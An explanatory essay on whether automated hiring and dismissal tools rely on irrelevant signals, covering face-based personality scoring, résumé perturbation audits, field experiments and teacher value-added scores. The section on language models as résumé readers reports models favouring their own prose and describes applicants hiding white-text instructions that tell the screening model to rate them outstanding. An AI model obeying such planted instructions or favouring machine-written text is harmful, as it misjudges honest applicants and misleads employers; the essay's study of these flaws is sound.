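Cornerstone's chief analytics officer, Michael Housman, said the company had found no evidence that the link was causal. He guessed that people who install a browser are informed consumers who make active choices. According to Government Executive, Cornerstone's clients didn't consider browsers when hiring because that would seem too intrusive.

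The finding would have been of little use to employers anyway. If half of a firm's applicants use a browser that had to be installed, hiring only from that half would lengthen the average stay by about 7 per cent compared with choosing at random. Getting along with the boss did more to keep people in their jobs than all the other variables combined, so a call centre that loses 45 per cent of its staff every year might do better to look at its managers.

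The analysis covered only people whom firms had hired, and the article doesn't say whether the browser added anything to the 45 minutes of answers that Cornerstone already had. More importantly, the link between browser and time in the job is unexplained. Perhaps Housman is right and the browser is a sign of initiative. But some people may have applied from a computer in a public library, where they couldn't install a browser. People without a computer at home may also leave jobs sooner because their lives are less stable. In that case, a firm that hired by browser would be rejecting people for being poor. Either explanation could account for the 15 per cent figure, and most people would judge the criterion very differently depending on which is true.

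How long the criterion would keep predicting good work also depends on the explanation. Microsoft has since retired Internet Explorer, and Chrome comes preinstalled on many devices, so using Chrome no longer shows that someone chose it. And once applicants heard about the rule, they could all install Firefox in a couple of minutes.

### Personality from a photograph

A face is harder to change. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used software that estimates five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a single photograph. Its developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers who also filled in personality questionnaires. Guenzel and colleagues ran it on the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who had earned an MBA at one of 110 American business schools and whose first job afterwards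 was in the United States.

Guenzel and colleagues ranked people by how "desirable" their traits were, meaning how well that mix of traits correlated with the outcome in question. In the first job after the degree, men in the top fifth earned 8.4 per cent more than men in the bottom fifth, and women in the top fifth earned 11.8 per cent more than women in the bottom fifth. After controls for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, such as blurriness and smiling, the differences fell to 4.3 per cent for men and 4.7 per cent for women. The top fifth also stayed longer in that first job, by 20 per cent for men and 37 per cent for women. The scores were only weakly related to grades and test results, so they could add to the information employers already use. Guenzel and colleagues also say that the vast majority of the variation in people's careers remains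 unexplained.

These samples are large, and the patterns are unlikely to be coincidences. But the researchers didn't measure how well anyone worked, and they didn't observe pay either. Their data provider, Revelio Labs, estimated pay from facts such as job title, company, location, experience and seniority. Two consultants who match on all of these would get nearly the same estimate, even if one did much worse work.

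The software may also detect little about personality. Its scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at between 0.14 and 0.36, depending on the trait and the sex, so they account for between 2 and 13 per cent of the variation in those answers. Guenzel and colleagues point out that people's ratings of themselves also correlate only modestly with their co-workers' ratings of them, at 0.30 to 0.41. They also found that photographs of the same person taken on average eight years apart gave similar scores, which shows that the measure is stable, but a measure of face shape could be stable too.

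Suppose that self-reported conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with good work in some job, and that the photograph score is related to the work only through this trait. Even with the highest reported correlation between the score and the trait, 0.36, the score would correlate with good work at 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.07. Applicants hired from the top 10 per cent by photograph score would do better work than applicants hired at random by an average of 0.13 standard deviations.

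Another explanation for the results is that recruiters look at faces too. If they favour people with certain faces, those people will get better jobs whatever their personality, and software that reads faces will predict who gets those jobs. Controlling for race and attractiveness removes part of this effect, but recruiters may also favour faces that look trustworthy or posh. An employer that adopted the software might therefore be automating its recruiters' tastes. Data on how well people did the work would help settle this, unless it consisted of ratings by bosses with the same tastes.

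Gizmodo called the study "AI phrenology", after the old practice of reading character from the skull. Birhane and Andrews (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions*, argue more broadly against machine learning that infers personal traits from photographs. They argue that its scientific and ethical faults often have the same causes and remedies. That seems right about hiring by photograph, where the lack of evidence about work is both a scientific fault and a reason for rejected applicants to complain. The photograph scores do predict something, so the comparison with phrenology goes a little too far, but nobody knows whether they predict good work.

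Guenzel and colleagues say that they aren't advocating the use of such scores in hiring. They note that a firm could adjust its software to give equal results across races and sexes, but would still face the harder question of whether it is ethical to reject one white man in favour of another because of his face. Someone who works hard to become more conscientious may get no credit for it, because the change may not show in their face. Even so, the abstract of the 2025 draft described the measure as suitable for wide adoption in hiring. The abstract of the revised version, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), no longer says this and warns about the technology's growing use in screening. It also reports that people earn more when their traits match the demands of their occupation, which is a little closer to a finding about the work but is still about wages.

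### Must the criterion cause good work?

An employer can defend a predictive criterion without knowing why it works. Suppose fast runners tend to wear blue shoes. Giving blue shoes to slow runners won't make them faster, but a coach looking for fast runners can use the shoes as a sign of speed if they are reliable enough. Hiring is mostly a matter of finding people who can already do the job, so a reliable sign is usually all an employer needs. Recruiters have always relied on signs they couldn't explain. An employer that throws out an accurate criterion because it can't explain it will hire more people who can't do the job and turn away more people who can.

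Race would often pass the same test, which is a problem for this defence. Guenzel and colleagues describe the predictive power of their photograph scores as comparable to that of race, and nobody takes this as a reason to hire by race. Someone who thinks prediction is enough can reply by distinguishing, as Creel and Hellman do, between whether a criterion works and whether an employer may use it. That reply is consistent, but it means that a criterion's being "relevant" is no longer much of a reason to use it.

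Kim and Hanson warn in *People Analytics and the Regulation of Information* that data mining finds relationships that may not be causal, and that relying on them "may result in arbitrary treatment of individuals". They make the point in a footnote and do not demand that every criterion be a cause. If their worry is that such relationships are unreliable, an employer could answer it by showing that the criterion keeps working for new applicants in new conditions.

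That answer wouldn't satisfy Pasquale (2018). *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid* discusses software said to recognise criminals by their faces, which he thinks would be incompatible with the rule of law even if it were 100 per cent accurate. He finds it "creepy" to base policy on the correlation when there is no evidence that the shape of a face affects criminality. If there were such evidence, officials could tell people to change their faces, which would be an alarming kind of control. He has no such objection to a program that finds diamonds by scanning the surface of a mountain, because a mountain, unlike a suspect, isn't owed an explanation.

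Pasquale is writing about the police, who have powers of arrest that employers lack. He relies on the principle that the authorities should give plausible reasons for investigating someone, which exists to limit the power of the state. This principle applies best to hiring when many employers use the same screener. It also requires a reason that a person can understand and dispute, which is different from a cause.

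Requiring that a criterion itself cause good work would rule out too much. Running 100 metres in 12 seconds last week doesn't make anyone fast next week, because training and physique cause both results. Nearly every test measures causes through their effects in this way, so a sensible requirement has to allow criteria that measure a cause of good work. But even shoe colour indicates foot size, and the browser may also qualify if Housman is right that installing one reflects a trait that also makes people stay.

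The main difference between the stopwatch and the shoes is how much else has to stay the same for each to predict speed. The link between trial times and race times depends on little besides running, but shoe colour predicts speed only while one shop's stock stays the same. The causal requirement is more useful if we read it as requiring employers to know what a correlation depends on, because they can then tell when to stop trusting it.

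Knowing the cause also matters when judging whether a criterion is fair to the person. Barocas and colleagues cite the sociologist Barbara Kiviat's study of car insurers' use of credit histories. Many US states limit how far insurers can count "extraordinary life circumstances" against a driver, such as the death of a spouse, child or parent. A death in the family can leave people short of money, which makes them more likely to claim for a minor accident. The bereavement may therefore cause the claim, but lawmakers protect the driver anyway because nobody is to blame for being bereaved. An employer might likewise find that career gaps predict lower sales and still decide not to hold one against a nurse who was caring for a dying parent.

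The principle that people shouldn't be judged on what they can't control doesn't work for everything employers look at. Barocas and colleagues concede that most attributes, such as income, are only partly a matter of choice. A sprinter didn't choose her muscle fibres, but the coach may still pick her for being fast. Lack of control seems to count most against criteria that only predict good work, where the employer could have looked at the work instead.

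### Can software make anything relevant?

The law professor Sandra Wachter thinks relevance is a poor test for deciding who deserves legal protection, though a common view is that discrimination law protects traits such as race because they are irrelevant to most decisions. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she writes that "AI can make everything relevant". AI is designed to find correlations where people see no connection, and it might find one between liking the colour green and being a desirable job candidate. She argues that if relevance were enough to permit the use of a new grouping, the law would no longer restrict such groupings at all.

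This is true of large datasets in one sense. With a million records, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.002, so an analyst could call a correlation of 0.005 statistically significant. By the formula above, an employer who hired the top 10 per cent on such a criterion would gain less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the criterion would be useless in practice even though it counted as relevant. But software can't make an arbitrary criterion useful, and a proper test on new applicants would show that most of these criteria don't help. Wachter's argument therefore works against a standard that any detectable correlation can meet, but it is weaker against one based on how much a criterion improves hiring.

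Wachter's conclusion is also about the scope of legal protection, so it doesn't excuse employers from showing that their criteria work. She proposes that good criteria should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent, and ethically and normatively acceptable, and she thinks AI makes these conditions effectively impossible to meet. Her main concern is people's lack of control. Software sorts them into groups they don't know about, such as dog owners or people who move a mouse in a certain way. People can't work on a trait they have never heard of, so in practice they can no more easily leave such a group than change a trait they were born with. She calls this artificial immutability.

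Telling people the criteria, which is the obvious remedy, would for some criteria destroy the stability that she also asks for. If a firm announces that it prefers Firefox users, applicants will soon switch to Firefox without becoming better workers. A typing test for typists doesn't have this problem, because applicants who practise for it become better typists. So some automated rules can meet her conditions, but this is very hard for a rule that relies on incidental signs.

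### What people accept

Surveys can help show whether people can accept the reason for a criterion. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Of these, 196 were workers from an online platform, and the other 380 roughly matched the US population. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used the program in bail decisions, and rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information. Among the online workers, 95 per cent thought it fair to use the defendant's current charges, and 21 per cent thought it fair to use education and behaviour at school.

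Respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether it could cause someone to break their bail. Relevance mattered most by far. Each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale multiplied by 2.47 the odds that a respondent would call the information fair to use, compared with 1.29 for causing someone to break bail. If a respondent had a 50 per cent chance of calling the information fair, one more point of relevance would raise that chance to about 71 per cent, and one more point of causation would raise it to about 56 per cent. Whether using the information would harm legally protected groups had no statistically significant effect.

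That result only weakly supports the view that relevance comes before fairness between groups. None of the ten kinds of information was race or sex, and the survey was about bail, where people may reason differently than about jobs. "Relevant for making this decision" is also vague enough that some respondents may have taken it to mean little more than "fair to use". Respondents disagreed most about the questions that involved causes, including whether a kind of information would lead to worse results for protected groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a single formula to predict most fairness verdicts from the eight ratings, so people seemed to disagree more about the facts than about how to weigh them. Albach and Wright extended the design to other kinds of decisions in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021) and reached a broadly similar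 conclusion.

A later survey by Kiviat, *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), helps show what people mean by relevance. She asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of personal data, including web browsing history, and told them that the data predicted claims or defaults. They still judged some kinds much fairer to use than others. Many said in their own words that they wanted a logical connection between the data and the outcome, and they objected to categories that lumped together people who deserved different treatment. If people feel the same way about jobs, a rejected applicant is unlikely to be satisfied by hearing that Firefox users stay 15 per cent longer.

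## Do automated hiring tools select on irrelevant signals?

Vendors seldom publish the criteria their hiring software uses, so outsiders have to infer them from the scores. In a perturbation test, the tester changes something about an application that shouldn't matter, such as the file format, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the score changes. A field experiment instead compares the people an employer hires with and without the tool. Perturbation tests have found many irrelevant signals, while several field experiments have found better results with automated tools. The same tool could respond to irrelevant signals and still improve hiring.

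### Verbs, bookshelves and file formats

Amazon's abandoned résumé screener is known for penalising women, but it also seems to have been bad at finding qualified people of either sex. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project, who said that from 2014 a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The team trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

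The models tracked about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to programming skills that most IT applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. A skill that everyone lists can't separate the applicants a company liked from the ones it didn't, even if nobody could do the job without it. The model therefore relies on other differences between applicants, which can easily be irrelevant to the job.

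Amazon edited the programs to ignore the gendered terms, but this did not make the remaining criteria relevant. Dastin's sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people and was returning almost random results when Amazon shut the project down. Nobody published test results, so these are insiders' impressions. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. By 2018 Amazon was using a much reduced version to remove duplicate profiles from databases. It has since described software that suggests roles for interns and new graduates, with recruiters reviewing every suggestion.

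In 2021 journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested software from the Munich company Retorio that estimated personality from video interviews. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, an actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Another test subject scored much higher on conscientiousness with a bookshelf or art behind him than in front of a plain wall. When the journalists darkened a Black woman's video, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the software was supposed to take sound into account.

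Retorio replied that the assessment takes such factors into account "just like in a normal job interview". The model may have learned to reward a bookshelf because people who rated its training videos thought someone with books looked careful. Retorio's co-founder said in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* that the product assisted recruiters and wasn't an automatic filter. The journalists used only a few performers, so we can't tell from their test how often a background changed who got a job.

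MIT Technology Review instead changed something that should matter, the language of the answers. The reporter Hilke Schellmann answered an automated phone interviewer from Curious Thing in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered the same questions by reading out a German Wikipedia article, and scored 6. Another product, MyInterview, transcribed the same German text as nonsensical English and rated her a 73 per cent match for an office job. A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had judged Schellmann's personality from her voice. This was a small test, with one person applying for one fake job, but it takes little statistical evidence to show that 6 out of 9 is the wrong English score for someone speaking only German.

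The most thorough of these early tests examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimated personality from a résumé or an online profile. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) bought subscriptions to both and recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. The vendors assumed that an applicant's personality is the same whichever document describes it. The researchers checked whether the scores were the same too, without asking whether personality matters at work.

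| What changed | Product | Correlation between the two sets of scores, lowest and highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé with or without a link to LinkedIn | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Same résumé a month later | Humantic AI | 0.96 to 1.00 |

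Some students scored about twice as high on Crystal's "steadiness" trait when their résumé was a PDF rather than plain text, and others scored about half as high. Rhea and colleagues used a common guideline that tests used to make decisions about individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95.

The LinkedIn result seems to come from an engineering shortcut. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI apparently took its information from LinkedIn instead of the résumé. It also saved which email address had appeared beside the link. When the researchers later submitted a page containing only that address, they got the same personality profile. In one case, the software had connected a student's LinkedIn page to the email address of a reference the student had listed.

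The two résumé versions in the LinkedIn comparison were scored about four months apart, which may explain part of the difference. The students were also a narrow group. The audit examined the two products as they were in 2020 and 2021, and it didn't cover their job-match scores or any hiring decisions.

### What a changed score proves

Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product can count as a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions, because a measure has to be consistent to be valid. But an inconsistent measure can still carry some information. In classical test theory, a test's reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of it, and a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of that reliability. If we treat a résumé and a LinkedIn profile as equivalent versions, Crystal's lowest figure of 0.23 would still allow a correlation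 with job performance of up to 0.48. The audit gives no reason to think that Crystal came near that limit, but it doesn't rule it out.

A hiring tool can be useful on average while an irrelevant signal decides most individual cases. Suppose a video interview score has a validity coefficient of 0.4, which is good for a hiring test. The vendor then releases an update that adds one standard deviation to the score of anyone with a bookshelf behind them. Half of applicants have one, and it has nothing to do with the work. The coefficient falls only to 0.36, so the employer would hardly notice. But if the employer hires the top 10 per cent of scorers, it hires about 17 per cent of applicants with bookshelves and fewer than 3 per cent of those without.

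A perturbation test can support a rejected applicant's complaint without showing that the employer should go back to its old method. The complaint is stronger the more the score moves relative to the usual gap between applicants. A half-point change on a 100-point scale would matter only to applicants right at the cut-off.

A tool can pass a perturbation test and still select on irrelevant signals. A rule that hires by phone number, for example, would give the same result if the background, lighting or file format changed. Castleman and colleagues' conditions for résumé screeners also require scores to change when qualifications do.

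### Language models as résumé readers

Amazon had to train its models on its own past applicants. An employer can now give a general language model two résumés and ask which is better, and applicants often write those résumés with the same kind of model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether this gives some applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common and had models write a new opening summary for each, leaving the rest unchanged. Each of nine models then chose between its own summaries and the human ones.

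Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to those written by people. After controls for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human-written ones. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chose its own summary about 91 per cent of the time when the two were otherwise comparable. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges thought the person's was better.

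Xu and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own writing, since earlier research found that models better at recognising it also favour it more. Some of their results point to a broader preference for machine-polished prose. For example, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human judges decided which summary was better, no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model, though there were too few judgements to rule out such a preference. Human employers also seem to like polished writing. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and others in which help from writing software improved applicants' résumés and raised their chances of being hired.

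The models saw only two summaries of the same person's career and no job description, so they had little to judge except the prose. In real hiring, the applicants' careers would differ too. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, each with four places to fill from five human-written summaries and five machine-written versions of them. Applicants who used the evaluator's own model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Applicants who all used that model would gain no advantage over one another, but anyone who still wrote their own summary would be at a disadvantage.

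The researchers tried two ways to reduce the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79 to 30 points for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote between the large model and two very small ones reduced the bias to between 23 and 30 points for all three large models tested.

The panel may have reduced self-preference only because the two small models were guessing, though. If they were, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time, which would halve both its bias and its advantage over chance in finding good candidates. A model that picked the better of two people 80 per cent of the time would manage only 65 per cent with two guessers on the panel. Xu and colleagues report how far self-preference fell, but not whether the panel still chose well. It might be more promising to extract everyone's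 qualifications into a standard form and give the model only that form to compare.

The problem may persist in newer models. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the larger models had the stronger bias. *When AI Screens Resumes, It Favors Its Own Kind, Study Shows* (2026) reports that the research firm i10x.ai found a pronounced self-preference in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is only one company's test, and all three developers have since released stronger models.

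The order of candidates can matter too. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (David Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models across 70 professions, giving them a job description and two suitable CVs at a time. Most of the models tended to choose whichever CV came first. When the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, several also tended to choose "Candidate A". A model receives both CVs as one text, so their order and labels can affect its choice.

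The effect of CV order is easier to fix than self-preference. An employer can run every comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, which doubles the small cost of each comparison. It can also have the model score each CV separately, so that there is no order. Shuffling the CVs, as researchers do in experiments, cancels out the bias across many applicants but doesn't help the person whose CV happened to come second.

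A résumé's formatting can introduce errors before the model evaluates it. Many systems first convert a PDF into plain text. If a résumé has two columns, the conversion may mix their lines together and put a job title beside the wrong dates, so the model evaluates an incorrect work history. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that scores for a system's final output hide failures at earlier stages, such as this conversion. Letting applicants see and correct the extracted text would catch many of these errors, but a better language model wouldn't help much if it received the same scrambled text.

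Some applicants deliberately add irrelevant signals to their résumés. They hide an instruction in white text on a white background, for example telling the model to rate them as an outstanding candidate. A recruiter can't see the instruction, but it appears in the extracted text, and language models don't reliably distinguish the material they are judging from the instructions they should follow. Mu and colleagues tested such attacks on résumé screening in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), and some kinds succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Warning the model about hidden instructions stopped only a small share of the attacks and increased the number of honest résumés it rejected. Employers may do better to compare the extracted text with an image of the page and remove any words that a person couldn't see. Applicants could still write the instruction in plain sight, but a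 recruiter might then notice it.

### Experiments that favour automated tools

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Sites started using it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. People hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer.

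Managers could overrule the test by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Those who did so more often ended up with hires who left sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they knew something the test missed. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them. This suggests that the managers were often mistaken or playing favourites.

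Length of stay can be a bad target, but it is closer to what employers want in jobs with high turnover. The researchers also had output data for some workers, and managers who made more exceptions didn't get more productive staff in return. But the study evaluated the test as a whole, so it doesn't show that every question was relevant. A test with several irrelevant questions could still beat a manager's hunch.

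In a larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still in the job after 30 days.

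The last figure is a share of all applicants, including those who never got a job. Because starts and 30-day retention rose by nearly the same proportion, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay a month as people who started after a human one. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* also reports no significant difference in dismissals. The AI interviews therefore produced more hires of roughly the same quality, at least on these measures, which is a real gain for a call centre that can't fill its vacancies.

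Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the voice agents as a technology for collecting information. Their experiment shows that software can ask the questions well, but not that it can judge the answers. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI.

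*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) comes closer to testing selection. In two field experiments, some shortlists drew on a report of an AI interview and others on résumés alone. Human interviewers then gave everyone shortlisted a final interview, without knowing which kind of shortlist each candidate came from. Candidates from the AI-informed shortlists passed more often, by 17.5 percentage points on one estimate and 20 on the other. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent ranges of about 1 to 34 points and −3 to 43 points respectively.

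Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview didn't complete it. Aka and Palikot think finishing it mostly reflected how motivated people were to find a job, not how well they would have done in the interview. Motivation may be relevant, but an invitation to talk to a machine for half an hour could also put off someone with two jobs or someone with other offers. The final interview also only predicts how well a person will work.

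In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman and colleagues (2022) tested models that scored personality from about 1,000 mock interviews. Models trained to match interviewers' impressions of personality gave fairly consistent results and predicted some academic outcomes. The study found little evidence to support models trained on interviewees' self-reported personality. This fits the bookshelf result, since software can learn to reproduce a viewer's impression without learning much about the person.

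*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff et al., 2024) describes automated scores for job skills such as communication. The scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with trained human raters' scores and, in five organisations, a correlation of 0.24 with measures of job performance. With a correlation of 0.24, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker about 58 per cent of the time. This evidence is useful, but some of the researchers worked for the vendor HireVue and had an interest in the result. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in 2021 but continued to use their intonation and behaviour, according to a Wired report listed in the AI Incident Database.

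Good results for one part of a hiring system don't show that the other parts work. Zhao and Wei selected 40 works on recruitment software to illustrate different kinds of system and evidence. None showed that software could safely make the final decision on its own.

### How well do people choose?

A validity coefficient of 0.24 looks better when compared with those of other selection methods. For many years, psychologists relied on a summary by Schmidt and Hunter, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). Sackett and colleagues revised many of its figures downwards in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

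| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Handwriting analysis | 0.02 | not revised |

Researchers mainly disagree about how to correct for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation among people already hired. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often raised their estimates far too much, because many studies tested existing staff whom the employer hadn't used the test to select. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that making no correction in such studies is also a mistake. Sackett and others then looked only at studies from this century and estimated an even lower correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance, 0.22.

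These figures also correct for the unreliability of managers' ratings as a measure of work, but HireVue's 0.24 does not. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the same correction would raise 0.24 to about 0.31. That would put the automated scores above the unstructured chat that many managers prefer, but below a good structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions and interviewers follow a scoring guide. The comparison is rough because five organisations are far fewer than the studies behind the table.

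Employers can select on an irrelevant criterion without a computer, as their use of handwriting analysis, or graphology, shows. Graphologists claim to read character from features such as the slant and size of letters, and employers, especially in France, have paid them to assess applicants. *The Predictive Validity of Graphological Inferences* (Neter and Ben-Shakhar, 1989) combined 17 studies and found that graphologists predicted job success no better than people with no training in graphology. Psychologists who knew nothing about graphology did slightly better than the graphologists.

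Graphologists' predictions sometimes had value, because applicants often wrote about their own lives. A graphologist could learn from the text that someone had managed a shop, but so could any other reader. When the writers all produced neutral text, the predictions were close to useless. This comparison works like a perturbation test, separating the effect of the handwriting, which graphologists say they use, from that of the content, which was helping them. A similar test would be worth trying on video interviews by giving the software only a transcript.

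### Why do employers buy tools without this evidence?

Employers have long bought weak selection methods, and software lets them apply these methods faster. A recruiter with 1,000 applications can see within a day that a tool has cut them to 50, but may wait a year to find out whether they were the right 50. Many employers are too small to find out. An employer would need test scores and performance data for about 190 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the two.

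A useless tool may appear to work. If 80 per cent of applicants can do the job, a tool that chooses at random will pick someone who can do it 80 per cent of the time. The manager sees these good hires but doesn't see the better applicants the tool rejected.

Vendors also sell benefits that an employer may want but can get without a valid test. An older Retorio sales page promised a personality profile "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity", high participation and a good experience for candidates. Evidence against a use is sometimes easy to find. Rhea and colleagues point out that Humantic AI and Crystal both gave scores on DiSC, a personality questionnaire whose publisher warns against using it to screen job applicants. They also quote psychologists who complained that shiny new products "often bamboozle recruiters".

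A bad hiring tool harms applicants as well as employers. Aka and Palikot note that AI interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to applicants, who spend their own time on them. Rejected applicants usually can't tell whether the tool made a mistake, so employers hear few complaints that it relies on irrelevant signals. Employers do hear about bias, because some laws require them to check for it.

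Competition probably also pushes employers to adopt these tools. The Guardian's *People interviewed by AI for jobs face discrimination risks, Australian study warns* (2025) cites a HireVue survey of 4,000 employers in which the share using AI in hiring rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2025. HireVue is a vendor and has reasons to publish a high number, and the US surveys of personnel managers found much lower ones. But a personnel manager who reads that most rivals have bought such software may find it harder to explain not having it.

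Buying an unvalidated tool can be a reasonable way to save money. If a recruiter's quick look at each résumé was no better than chance, software that is no better than chance does the same job for less. Drawing lots would cost even less and treat applicants more evenly, but few managers would want to defend that to their board, whereas a score out of 100 looks like a reason even if nobody has checked what it measures.

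In Poets&Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, Jabarian advises firms to stop relying on vendors' case studies and run randomised tests. A large employer could do this fairly cheaply by letting one applicant in twenty through to the next stage whatever their score. After a year, it could compare the people it hired from that group with its other hires to learn something about the applicants its software normally rejects.

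## Do automated dismissal criteria measure the work?

An employer deciding whom to dismiss can usually look at years of its employees' work, so it should need fewer indirect signs than an employer reading résumés. But the head office of a large organisation can't watch everyone and may rely instead on numbers that software calculates from test results, keystrokes or customer complaints.

The best-documented numbers of this kind come from American public schools. Around 2010, many states and districts began to judge teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved, and some used the results to set pay or decide whom to dismiss.

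### From pupils' tests to a teacher's score

A class's average test score says little about its teacher, because some pupils would do well whoever taught them. Value-added models try to separate out the teacher's contribution. As Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* explains, they estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' progress in yearly tests, after allowing for the pupils' earlier scores and their demographics. In the simplest version, a statistician predicts each pupil's score from that information and then calculates

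teacher's score = average of (actual score − predicted score) over the teacher's pupils.

If the model predicts an average of 60 for a class and the pupils average 63, their teacher gets +3.

Some of that difference is luck. One pupil has a cold on the day of the test and another guesses well. Suppose this luck has a standard deviation of 10 points for a single pupil. In a class of 25, most of it averages out, which leaves a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points, in the teacher's score. If real differences between teachers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the teachers' scores will have a standard deviation of √(2.5² + 2²), or about 3.2 points. If teachers made no difference, the scores would still have a standard deviation of 2 points.

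If a district used these scores to dismiss the bottom 5 per cent of its teachers after one year, and everything followed a bell curve, nearly all those dismissed would really be below average, but slightly fewer than half would really be among the worst 5 per cent.

In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) applied common value-added models to the height of New York City pupils, which teachers can't plausibly affect. Because of such noise, the models still produced teacher "effects" on height that varied nearly as much as those on maths and reading.

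Bitler and colleagues concluded that the height effects were mostly noise. Another possible explanation was that children who were about to grow quickly somehow ended up with certain teachers, a bias that might affect test scores in a similar way. Noise is less of a problem than bias for value-added models, because it shrinks when a district averages several years. In the example above, averaging three classes of 25 would reduce the luck in a teacher's score from 2 points to about 1.2. Averaging over years also reduces the effect of bad luck that hits a whole class at once, such as building work outside the window during the test, but it doesn't help a teacher whose employer acts on a single year.

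### The case for value-added scores

The strongest evidence for the scores comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014), which used school and tax records for more than one million children to look for bias. The tax records included facts about the children's parents that the value-added models had left out. If teachers with high scores had simply been given children from richer homes, those facts should have explained part of the scores.

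Chetty and colleagues looked at what happened when teachers moved. Suppose a teacher with a high score leaves a school's fourth grade and a teacher with an average score takes over. If the scores reflect teaching, the next fourth-grade class should do worse by about the amount the scores predict. If the scores reflect which pupils a teacher used to get, the move should make little difference. The researchers found little bias in models that controlled for pupils' earlier test scores.

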